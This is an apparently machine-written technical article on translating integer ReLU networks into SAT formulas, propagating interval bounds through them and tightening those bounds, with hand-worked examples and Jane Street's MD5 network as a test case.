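# Interval bounds and SAT encodings of ReLU networks

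## Neural networks, integer values and the satisfiability problem

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. When every number is an integer, one can translate the computation into a formula of Boolean logic and give it to a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. The solver can then determine which input, if any, produces a given output. A naive translation of even a modest network is usually far too large to solve, so much of the practical work goes into proving beforehand that each neuron can take only a narrow range of values. One demanding test case is a hand-built network, published by the trading firm Jane Street, that computes the MD5 hash.

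### Networks of integers

In a feed-forward network, values move in one direction, from the input through a series of layers to the output. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed numbers (its weights), adds up the products, and adds one more fixed number (its bias). The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. If $h^{(\ell-1)}$ is the list of values leaving layer $\ell-1$, the next layer computes

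$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max(0,\, z^{(\ell)}),$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(\ell)}$ the biases and $z^{(\ell)}$ the pre-activations, and where $h^{(0)}$ is the input $x$. Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Some networks leave it off the last layer.

A small example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each an integer from 0 to 3, and two neurons:

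$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

The weights are 1 and −1 in the first layer and 2 and 1 in the second, and all biases are zero. For the input (3, 1) the pre-activations are 2 and −2, so $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and the output is 4. For (1, 3) the two neurons trade places and the output is 2. These are the outputs for all sixteen inputs:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ | $x_2=2$ | $x_2=3$ |
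|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $x_1=1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1=2$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1=3$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The network outputs the distance between its inputs, doubled when $x_1$ is the larger. The output is never 5, although it can be 4 or 6.

If a ReLU network's inputs, weights and biases are integers, every node has an integer value, because sums and products of integers are integers and ReLU maps integers to integers. Each node also has only finitely many possible values, because there are finitely many inputs and the input determines the value of every node. Everything the network can do can therefore be described in logic by a finite list of statements, such as "$h_1$ equals 2", that are each either true or false.

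Most networks use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The function $x/(1+|x|)$ never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value drops from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at an input slightly above 15. They note that discrepancies like this are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that existing tools produce by treating a network's numbers as exact reals. Integer arithmetic has no rounding, provided the numbers fit the format. Quantized networks, whose weights and activations are low-precision integers, come close to this, but many round or clip intermediate results, and a faithful formula has to include those rules.

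### Asking for an input

The solver must decide whether some allowed input gives the output a particular value. A slightly more general version, with linear constraints on the input and on the output, is called reachability. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) distinguishes reachability from testing a network on a sample of inputs. Safety checks reduce to the same question, because the property "every input in set A gives an output in set B" fails exactly when the solver's search has a counterexample to find, namely an input in A that gives an output outside B.

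A solver can also help someone understand an unfamiliar network from its weights. After reading the weights, they might guess that a neuron is positive only when two input bytes agree, or that an output never exceeds 1. The solver can then search for an input that violates the guess. If it finds one, they can run the network on that input to see what happens. If it proves that none exists, the guess holds for every allowed input.

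Sampling cannot give that second answer. If each of the small network's two inputs ranges from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 3, there are 65,536 possible input pairs. Exactly one of them, (255, 0), gives the output 510, and none gives 509. A thousand random trials will miss 510 about 98 times in 100, so a typical test finds neither value. However, we can prove that 509 is impossible. The two pre-activations are negatives of each other, so at most one of the neurons is positive. If $h_2 = 0$, the output is $2h_1$, which is even, and if $h_1 = 0$, the output is $h_2$, which is at most 255. This proof covers all 65,536 pairs without testing any of them, but it requires integer inputs, since $x_1 = 254.5$ and $x_2 = 0$ would give exactly 509.

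One can test every possible two-byte input. Ten bytes allow $2^{80}$ inputs, about $10^{24}$, which is too many to test, so the only kind of proof available is a proof by cases.

### Clauses, propagation and conflicts

A SAT solver works on Boolean variables, which are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is an "or" of literals. The solver's input is a list of clauses that must all hold, a format called conjunctive normal form (CNF). Variables can represent statements about a network, such as "$h_1$ equals 2", and clauses can represent the arithmetic that relates them.

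Here is a formula with four variables and five clauses, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or":

1. ¬a ∨ b
2. ¬a ∨ c
3. ¬b ∨ ¬c
4. a ∨ d
5. a ∨ ¬d ∨ b

The first clause amounts to "if a, then b". The third forbids b and c from being true together.

The solver's basic inference is unit propagation, which makes the last literal of a clause true when all the others are false. At the start every clause has at least two undetermined literals, so the solver has nothing to propagate and must guess. Suppose it guesses that d is true. Clause 5 shrinks to "a or b", which still has two undetermined literals. Suppose it next guesses that a is true. Then clause 1 forces b, clause 2 forces c, and clause 3 is violated.

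A simple search would now undo the last guess and continue, but a modern solver first works out which guesses caused the conflict. Clause 3 failed because b and c were both true, and both followed from a alone, not from the guess about d. So the solver adds a new clause, ¬a, which follows from clauses 1 to 3 and therefore rules out no solution. Since the new clause does not depend on d, the solver can discard both guesses at once. From ¬a, clause 4 forces d to be true, clause 5 forces b to be true, and clause 3 forces c to be false. All five clauses hold, and because every step after the learnt clause was forced, this is the only solution.

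Adding a sixth clause, a ∨ c, makes the formula unsatisfiable. The search runs as before up to ¬a, but then d, b and c are all forced to be true and clause 3 fails again. No guess remains to be undone, so the chain of learnt clauses and propagations proves that the formula has no solution. A solver's proof of a "no" answer about a network has the same form, but the chain may run to millions of steps.

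This procedure is called conflict-driven clause learning. Vanhove (2024), in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning*, builds it from the same parts and adds the refinements that current solvers share, including better rules for choosing the next guess, restarts, and deleting old learnt clauses.

Unit propagation is fast, but it doesn't find every implied literal. Clauses 1 to 3 implied ¬a before the search began, but propagation alone did not derive it, so the solver had to guess wrongly first. How much propagation can derive depends on how the constraint is encoded. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, call an encoding "propagation complete" if unit propagation alone always finds either the forced literal or a contradiction. Their example is the constraint that at most one of several variables is true. Under a propagation-complete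 encoding, setting one of them to true immediately makes all the others false. Two correct formulas for the same network can therefore differ a good deal in how much guessing the solver has to do.

### How hard the problem is

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for all of NP. 3-SAT, in which each clause has three literals, is NP-complete too. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems is the open question of P versus NP.

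Finding inputs to ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017 and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021, according to Alsmann and colleagues, who show that it remains true for quantized networks. One half of the proof is easy in the quantized case: the certificate is the input itself, and checking it means running the network once. The other half turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each Boolean variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and "not $x$" becomes $\max(0, 1-x)$. For a clause, let $s$ be the sum of its literals' values; then

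$$\max(0, s) - \max(0, s-1)$$

is 0 when $s = 0$ and 1 otherwise, which is what "or" requires. A last neuron adds up the $n$ clause values and subtracts $n-1$, so that after its ReLU the output is 1 if every clause holds and 0 if any fails. The construction handles shorter clauses in the same way. The five-clause formula above becomes a network with four inputs that outputs 1 only for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1. To find the input that produces a 1 is to solve the formula.

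With real-valued inputs, all of the difficulty sits in the ReLUs. Once someone has fixed which neurons are positive, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finishes the job in polynomial time. Integers take that comfort away. Consider a single neuron with 0/1 inputs and positive integer weights, and ask whether its weighted sum can equal a given number. This is the Subset Sum problem, itself NP-complete, and no ReLU in it ever does anything. (The hardness needs large weights. If the sums stay small, a table of the reachable sums, built up one input at a time, answers the question quickly.)

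For a network whose numbers are already quantized, the problem is NP-complete, even with properties that refer to individual bits. Some people claim that quantization raises the problem from NP to PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Alsmann and colleagues trace this claim to a misreading of a 2021 result by Henzinger and colleagues, which concerns bit-level properties and networks given in full precision with a separate description of the number format.

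Exhaustive search solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in about $2^n$ steps in the worst case. Monien and Speckenmeyer published an algorithm in 1985 that cuts this to roughly $1.618^n$, as the applied mathematician Cook recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. For a hundred variables, this reduces the number of steps from about $10^{30}$ to $10^{21}$. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but the growth stayed exponential. This experience led to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case.

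The conjecture is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats every such bound, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. Mathematicians soon wrote simpler versions, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

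$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it is still about 0.97 when $n$ is a million.

This has no practical effect, at least for OpenAI's algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to compute the size at which the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even in its better version, the threshold is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

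A second reason not to expect much from the new algorithm for networks is that its bound depends on the number of variables in the formula, and a formula that describes a network has variables for all the intermediate nodes as well as for the input. A network with 80 input bits might need a million variables, and a bound only slightly below $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is far worse than trying all $2^{80}$ inputs. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow makes the same point about other NP problems, saying that translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. One of his examples is Subset Sum, the single-neuron problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

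These are all worst-case results, and real formulas are often much easier. Vanhove notes that SAT problems from industry tend to have structure that makes them efficiently solvable. One precise form of structure is low treewidth, where treewidth measures how closely the pattern of variables sharing clauses resembles a tree. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Wietheger, 2026) starts from the known result that SAT is solvable in linear time on formulas whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Densely connected networks are less likely to benefit from this than networks with mostly zero weights. If each of 100 neurons has a nonzero weight on each of 100 neurons in the layer before, the resulting formula will typically have a treewidth of at least about 100.

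## How interval bounds pass through a ReLU network

An interval bound on a node consists of a lower and an upper limit on its value, proven to hold for every allowed input. In the small network above, whose inputs range from 0 to 3, the neuron $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has the interval bound [0, 3] because the difference is at most 3 − 0 and the ReLU turns every negative value into zero. A formula for that network therefore needs to represent only four values of $h_1$. Interval bound propagation computes such limits for a whole network layer by layer, starting from limits on the input.

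### The rule for one layer

Suppose that each value $h_j$ leaving the previous layer lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The weighted sum in a neuron of the next layer is smallest when every $h_j$ with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every $h_j$ with a negative weight sits at its upper limit. It is largest the other way round. Let $W^+$ be the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by zero, and $W^-$ the matrix with its positive entries replaced by zero. The limits on the pre-activations are then

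$$\underline{z} = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

and the limits after the ReLU are $\max(0, \underline{z})$ and $\max(0, \overline{z})$. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, state the rule in this form and stress that the split by sign is necessary. Without it, the limits on $x_1 - x_2$ for two inputs between 97 and 122 would come out as 97 − 97 and 122 − 122, as if the two inputs were always equal.

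Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that the limits on the first layer's pre-activations are the best possible if the inputs can take any combination of values in their ranges. For each limit, some allowed input puts every $x_j$ at the end of its range that the rule uses. In later layers there may be no input that does this, and then the interval is wider than necessary.

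### Why the intervals never exclude a reachable value

For every allowed input, the value of every node lies in the interval computed for it. The proof is by induction over the layers. The base case holds because an allowed input lies in the input range by definition.

For the induction step, assume that $l_j \le h_j \le u_j$ holds for every node $j$ of one layer. Multiplying by a positive or zero weight $w$ keeps the order, and multiplying by a negative one reverses it:

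$$w\,l_j \le w\,h_j \le w\,u_j \quad (w \ge 0), \qquad\qquad w\,u_j \le w\,h_j \le w\,l_j \quad (w < 0).$$

Adding up these inequalities over all $j$, and then adding the bias, gives $\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}$ for each neuron of the next layer. ReLU never decreases, so

$$\max(0, \underline{z}) \le \max(0, z) \le \max(0, \overline{z}).$$

The claim therefore holds for the next layer too, and so for all of them.

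The argument needs only an order in which each node comes after its inputs, so it also covers networks with connections that skip layers. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves this general version in the proof assistant Lean, along with a second theorem about the procedure its software runs.

A formula can therefore leave out every value outside the intervals without losing a solution. If someone asks whether the network can produce an output outside the output's interval, the answer is "no", and there is no need to run the solver. However, a value inside an interval may still be unreachable.

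The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, a sum depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that intervals computed for one order can miss a result that the hardware produces in another, even when the software rounds every limit outward. Integer sums don't depend on the order, but the limits can grow much larger than any value the network takes, so the number format has to be big enough to hold them. The 32-bit floating-point format, PyTorch's default, represents every integer only up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), while Python's integers have no fixed maximum.

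### Nine neurons worked by hand

Take a network that reads two characters, and suppose that both are lowercase letters. Computers store "a" as 97 and "z" as 122, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from 97 to 122. The first layer has four neurons:

$$p_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad p_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$
$$p_3 = \max(0, x_1 - 127), \quad p_4 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 150).$$

The second has three, and the third has two, which are the outputs:

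$$q_1 = \max(0, 1 - p_1 - p_2), \quad q_2 = \max(0, 1 - p_3), \quad q_3 = \max(0, p_4 - 2p_1),$$
$$y_1 = \max(0, q_1 + q_2 - 1), \quad y_2 = \max(0, q_3 - 4q_1).$$

The neuron $q_1$ is 1 when the two characters are equal and 0 otherwise. The neuron $q_2$ is 1 when the first character's code is at most 127, the last ASCII code. The output $y_1$ is the logical AND of $q_1$ and $q_2$. The remaining neurons compute a number with no particular meaning.

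| Node | Lower limit before ReLU | Upper limit before ReLU | Range after ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 97 − 122 = −25 | 122 − 97 = 25 | 0 to 25 | undecided |
| $p_2$ | 97 − 122 = −25 | 122 − 97 = 25 | 0 to 25 | undecided |
| $p_3$ | 97 − 127 = −30 | 122 − 127 = −5 | 0 | always off |
| $p_4$ | 97 + 97 − 150 = 44 | 122 + 122 − 150 = 94 | 44 to 94 | always on |
| $q_1$ | 1 − 25 − 25 = −49 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
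| $q_2$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | always on |
| $q_3$ | 44 − 2·25 = −6 | 94 − 2·0 = 94 | 0 to 94 | undecided |
| $y_1$ | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 to 1 | always on |
| $y_2$ | 0 − 4·1 = −4 | 94 − 4·0 = 94 | 0 to 94 | undecided |

The node $q_1$ narrows to 0–1, although the two nodes that feed it have 26 possible values each. The node $p_3$ is constant, because no lowercase letter has a code above 127, and this makes $q_2$ constant as well. The node $q_3$ still has 95 possible values, which makes the interval for $y_2$ wide too.

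For two example inputs, every value lies in its interval in the table. For "ee" (101, 101), the first layer gives 0, 0, 0 and 52, the second gives 1, 1 and 52, and the outputs are 1 and 48. For "hi" (104, 105), the first layer gives 0, 1, 0 and 59, the second gives 0, 1 and 59, and the outputs are 0 and 59.

### Always on, always off, undecided

The limits before the ReLU determine the last column of the table. If the lower limit is at least zero, the ReLU is always on and passes its input through unchanged. If the upper limit is at most zero, the ReLU is always off and outputs zero. If the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is positive, the ReLU is undecided. Tjeng and colleagues call these three cases stably active, stably inactive and unstable, and a ReLU in either of the first two cases is stable.

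*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a neuron is stable only if its bounds exclude zero. That definition would leave $y_1$ undecided. It has no benefit in an exact integer network, because "pass through" and "output zero" give the same result at zero.

"Undecided" describes the limits, and the neuron itself may never switch. For lowercase letters the pre-activation of $q_3$ is never below 19, so its ReLU is in fact always on, but the interval starts at −6 and cannot establish this. (This is an overestimate of the kind that the next section explains.)

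Stable ReLUs need no case distinction. An undecided ReLU can be on or off, so $U$ undecided ReLUs allow at most $2^U$ combinations of phases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this as the worst-case growth for exact methods that branch on them. Each ReLU that the bounds show to be stable halves this maximum. In the example, five undecided ReLUs leave at most 32 combinations, compared with 512 for nine. For integer inputs, even one combination can be hard, as the Subset Sum problem showed, so $2^U$ doesn't measure the whole difficulty. It also doesn't measure how many values each node can still take, which matters for an encoding with one Boolean variable per value.

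### The cost, and what happens in deep networks

Applied literally, the rule takes four matrix products per layer, since $W^+$ and $W^-$ each multiply both the lower and the upper limits. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reduce this to two by tracking each interval's midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$:

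$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. An ordinary evaluation of the network takes one matrix product per layer, so the whole computation costs about as much as two evaluations.

With integers, doubling both quantities avoids halves. If $s = l + u$ and $d = u - l$, the update is $s' = Ws + 2b$ and $d' = |W|d$, and the new limits are $(s' - d')/2$ and $(s' + d')/2$. For $q_3$, the inputs $p_4$ and $p_1$ have sums 138 and 25 and differences 50 and 25, so $s' = 138 - 2 \cdot 25 = 88$ and $d' = 50 + 2 \cdot 25 = 100$. The limits are therefore −6 and 94, as in the table.

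The work on a layer does not depend on how many layers came before it, and the computation visits each layer only once. In tests reported in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024), a plain interval pass took less than 0.06 seconds on an ordinary processor for each of six networks. The largest had either four layers of 1,024 neurons or six layers of 500.

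Jane Street's MD5 network is far deeper, with 2,721 linear layers, and takes up 1.1 GB, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026). At four bytes per number, that is about 275 million numbers, most of them weights. An interval pass therefore needs some 550 million multiplications, which take seconds on a laptop. A method that solves two optimisation problems for every neuron would be much slower on a network of this size.

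A fast pass is of little use if its intervals are too wide. Le and colleagues rank interval propagation as the fastest and loosest of the main methods, and note that its bounds often become vacuous in deep networks. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the bounds loosen quickly with depth. These findings suggest that an interval pass through 2,721 layers would produce nothing useful.

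Networks built by hand from logic gates can escape this. If $x$ and $y$ are each between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{not } x = \max(0, 1 - x), \qquad x \text{ and } y = \max(0, x + y - 1)$$

have intervals within [0, 1] as well. Any logical function can be composed from "not" and "and", so a circuit made only of these two gates keeps every node within 0–1, however many layers it has. The neuron $q_1$ shows something stronger. Its weights are all negative, the values that feed it cannot be negative, and its bias is 1, so its upper limit is 1 no matter how loose the incoming intervals are. A neuron like this stops the widening, and the layers after it start again from a range of two values.

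A wide interval in such a network can also be accurate. A neuron that packs eight independent bits into a byte, with weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 128, has the interval [0, 255] and takes all 256 integer values in it.

Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student, Alex, tried integer linear programming on the MD5 network, then propagated bounds through it layer by layer. Under assumptions the account describes as fairly conservative, many nodes stayed within bounds as tight as 0–1, so he switched to a SAT solver, with one Boolean variable for each value a node could still take.

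### Choosing the input range

The intervals depend on the fixed weights and on the input range, which the person running the analysis chooses. The following table repeats the example for three ranges: any byte, the printable ASCII characters, and lowercase letters.

| | Any byte (0–255) | Printable (32–126) | Lowercase (97–122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$, $p_2$ | 0 to 255 | 0 to 94 | 0 to 25 |
| $p_3$ | 0 to 128 | 0 | 0 |
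| $p_4$ | 0 to 360 | 0 to 102 | 44 to 94 |
| $q_1$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $q_2$ | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $q_3$ | 0 to 360 | 0 to 102 | 0 to 94 |
| $y_1$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $y_2$ | 0 to 360 | 0 to 102 | 0 to 94 |
| Undecided ReLUs | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Possible values, all nodes together | 1,730 | 505 | 299 |

Restricting the input to printable characters gives most of the gain. Restricting it further to letters settles only one more ReLU, $p_4$. In trained networks, the width of the output grows roughly in proportion to the width of the input. When Szász and Bánhelyi made the input intervals five times as wide, the average output interval of each of their six networks became between 4.6 and 9 times as wide.

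Tjeng and colleagues measured how this affects the search. Their program checks whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit can alter a classifier's answer. It uses mixed integer programming, a relative of SAT solving that handles linear constraints directly. Normally it computes the bounds for the small region around each image. In one test, they instead computed the bounds for all possible images and only then restricted the problem to that region. The problem was the same, but the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of search nodes rose from about 2 to about 650.

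A proof that no input gives a certain output covers only the range assumed for the inputs, so a narrower range gives a weaker result. Any input the solver finds is valid regardless of the range. For example, the upper bound on $y_2$ is 94 for lowercase letters, so no search is needed to show that no lowercase input gives 100. But the printable string "|~", with codes 124 and 126, gives exactly 100.

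Jane Street's puzzle could easily have gone wrong in this way. The answer was two lowercase English words joined by a space, which has code 32. With a range of 97 to 122 for every character, even a perfect solver would have returned "no". The sample input supplied with the puzzle, "vegetable dog", already contained a space. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* adds that the network reads 55 characters and that zeros fill the unused positions, so the range must also include 0. Because an interval cannot have gaps, the smallest one that covers 0, 32 and the letters is [0, 122], which has 123 values although only 28 of them can occur.

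Since an interval pass takes little compute, one can split the problem by the lengths of the two words. Once these lengths are fixed, each position holds a letter, the space or a zero, and each of these has a narrow range. There are 1,431 pairs of lengths that fit into 55 characters. Running a pass for each pair is feasible, but each pass leaves its own problem for the solver, and all 1,431 problems would have to be unsatisfiable to rule out every input of this form.

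The source of the input range also matters. *Collision-Resilient All-to-All Broadcast Scheduling in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) takes the limits for its networks from the definition of the scheduling problem rather than from the extremes of the training data, so the resulting bounds hold for every input that can arise. Mohammadi and colleagues, who work with features such as age and income, suggest deriving the limits from the dataset. A proof based on those limits doesn't cover someone older than everyone in the data.

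The formula has to include the input range as a constraint, whatever that range is. If the inputs are lowercase letters, $p_4$ is always on, so a formula may replace it with $x_1 + x_2 - 150$. For "AA" (65, 65), that expression is −20, but the network computes 0. If the formula still allowed capital letters, the solver could return an input that does not work on the actual network.

### One pass before the search

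The interval pass runs once, before the solver starts. It moves only from input to output and does not use the target output. Its results hold for every allowed input, so the solver never has to retract them.

During the search, the solver can also infer backwards through the network, which the interval pass cannot do. Suppose the wanted output is $y_1 = 1$. Since $q_2$ is always 1, $q_1$ must be 1, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0 and the two characters are equal. Unit propagation works in both directions, provided that the encoding supports the inference. If a conclusion depends on one of the solver's guesses, the solver drops it when it takes back that guess.

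Some verification programs combine the two. They split the problem into cases, for instance by fixing the phase of a ReLU, and compute new bounds for each case so they can rule some out early. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists nine current tools that use bound propagation either in this way or on its own. A general-purpose SAT solver does not recompute bounds this way. It has only the clauses it was given and those it has learnt, so any range that the first pass fails to narrow goes into the formula at full width.

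Interval bounds can also be used in training. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers partly on their worst-case outputs, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. They began with no perturbation of the image and widened the input intervals gradually. As the weights adapted, the initially loose bounds became tight. For handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly fell to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), interval propagation still underlies most training of this kind. Such training can't help with a finished network such as Jane Street's, because the weights are already fixed. Tighter intervals then have to come from a narrower input range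 or a better way of computing the bounds.

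## Why interval bounds overestimate, and how to tighten them

In the nine-neuron example, $q_3 = \max(0, p_4 - 2p_1)$. Interval arithmetic gives $p_4 - 2p_1$ a lower bound of −6, although its true minimum over pairs of lowercase letters is 19. The −6 is 44 − 2·25, which combines the minimum of $p_4$ with the maximum of $p_1$. But $p_4 = x_1 + x_2 - 150$ is 44 only when both characters are "a", and $p_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ is 25 only when the first is "z" and the second is "a", so no input produces both values. Interval arithmetic combines them because it stores only one range per node, with no record of which values occur together.

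Interval arithmetic can overestimate a range because it treats two quantities computed from the same input as independent. This is the dependency problem, which Szász and Bánhelyi call the main reason for overestimation in networks. In their small example, interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0 to 5, but an output of 5 would require two hidden neurons to take values that no input gives them at the same time.

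### Worked example: AND, XOR and a clamp

Logic gates built from ReLUs show the problem in its simplest form. Let $a$ and $b$ be two bits, each with the interval [0, 1]. Interval bounds do not overestimate the output of the AND gate $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which also has the interval [0, 1].

Exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, takes two layers:

$$g = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad x = \max(0,\, a + b - 2g).$$

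If both bits are 1, then $g = 1$ and the output is correctly 1 + 1 − 2·1 = 0. Interval arithmetic computes the upper limit as 1 + 1 − 2·0 = 2, which is impossible because it would require both bits to be 1 and their AND to be 0. The output gets the interval [0, 2], although its true values are 0 and 1.

The spurious value widens the interval at the next gate. If both inputs of an XOR have the interval [0, $u$], the output gets [0, 2$u$], so the upper limit doubles at each level of a balanced tree of XORs. After ten levels it is 1,024, although the node's actual value is always 0 or 1. Such a tree has 1,024 input bits, and a chain of XORs over the same bits would also reach 1,024, because each XOR's upper limit is the sum of its inputs' upper limits. The bounds get much worse when a circuit uses each value several times, because the upper limit can then keep doubling with depth while the number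 of input bits stays fixed. After a thousand levels of doubling, the upper limit has 302 digits.

The clamp $1 - \max(0, 1 - y)$ prevents this. For any node $y$ that is never negative, it equals $y$ if $y$ is at most 1, and 1 otherwise. If $y$ is in [0, 2], then $1 - y$ is in [−1, 1], the ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1]. Clamping the XOR changes none of its values and keeps the whole tree within [0, 1].

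| Gate | Formula | True values | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0, 1 | 0 to 1 |
| XOR | $x = \max(0, a+b-2g)$ | 0, 1 | 0 to 2 |
| XOR, as a sum | $\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, b-a)$ | 0, 1 | 0 to 2 |
| XOR, clamped | $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ | 0, 1 | 0 to 1 |

So the tightness of an interval depends on how the gate is written as well as on what it computes. If $y$ might also be negative, the clamp needs a second ReLU inside. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the interval bounds of this two-sided clamp are exact for every input interval. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below the range and the outer one cuts off everything above it. By adding up such clamps, they can write any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable as a network with exact interval bounds.

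A range of [0, 1] can still be an overestimate. The gate "$a$ and not $a$" always outputs 0, but if separate neurons compute "not" and "and", interval arithmetic gives it the range [0, 1]. A solver then has to derive that the node is constant.

### Worked example: an equality test

Three ReLUs are enough to test whether a byte $v$ equals a fixed number $t$:

$$e = \max(0, v - t - 1) - 2\max(0, v - t) + \max(0, v - t + 1).$$

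For $v = t$ the three terms are 0, 0 and 1. For smaller $v$ all three are zero, and for larger $v$ they cancel, so $e$ is 1 when $v = t$ and 0 otherwise. The MD5 network contains tests of this kind. With $t = 199$ and $v$ between 0 and 255, the three ReLUs have the intervals [0, 55], [0, 56] and [0, 57], so the interval for $e$ runs from −2·56 = −112 to 55 + 57 = 112. This interval contains 225 integers, although $e$ can only be 0 or 1.

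The same test can be written in a better form, $\max(0,\, 1 - \max(0, v - t) - \max(0, t - v))$, whose upper limit is always 1, as it is for the neuron $q_1$. But someone analysing a finished network cannot choose the form, and has to recover the lost information another way.

### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

The best-known remedy keeps a linear expression in place of a bare number. Its usual name is CROWN. Baader and colleagues note that another well-known method, DeepPoly, is mathematically identical. To bound a node, the method starts from the node's own formula and replaces the neurons in it, layer by layer, with expressions in the layer before, until only the network's inputs are left. Weighted sums pass through this exactly. An undecided ReLU whose pre-activation $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ is not linear, so the method encloses it between two straight lines:

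$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. To compute a lower bound, we use the lower line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each neuron with a negative coefficient. To compute an upper bound, we swap the two lines.

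For the lower limit of $p_4 - 2p_1$ with lowercase letters, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The ReLU of $p_4$ is always on, so $x_1 + x_2 - 150$ replaces it exactly.
2. The coefficient of $p_1$ is negative, so $p_1$ needs its upper line. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −25 and 25, which gives $p_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 25)$.
3. Substituting both gives $x_1 + x_2 - 150 - (x_1 - x_2 + 25) = 2x_2 - 175$.
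4. The smallest allowed $x_2$ is 97, so the lower limit is 194 − 175 = 19.

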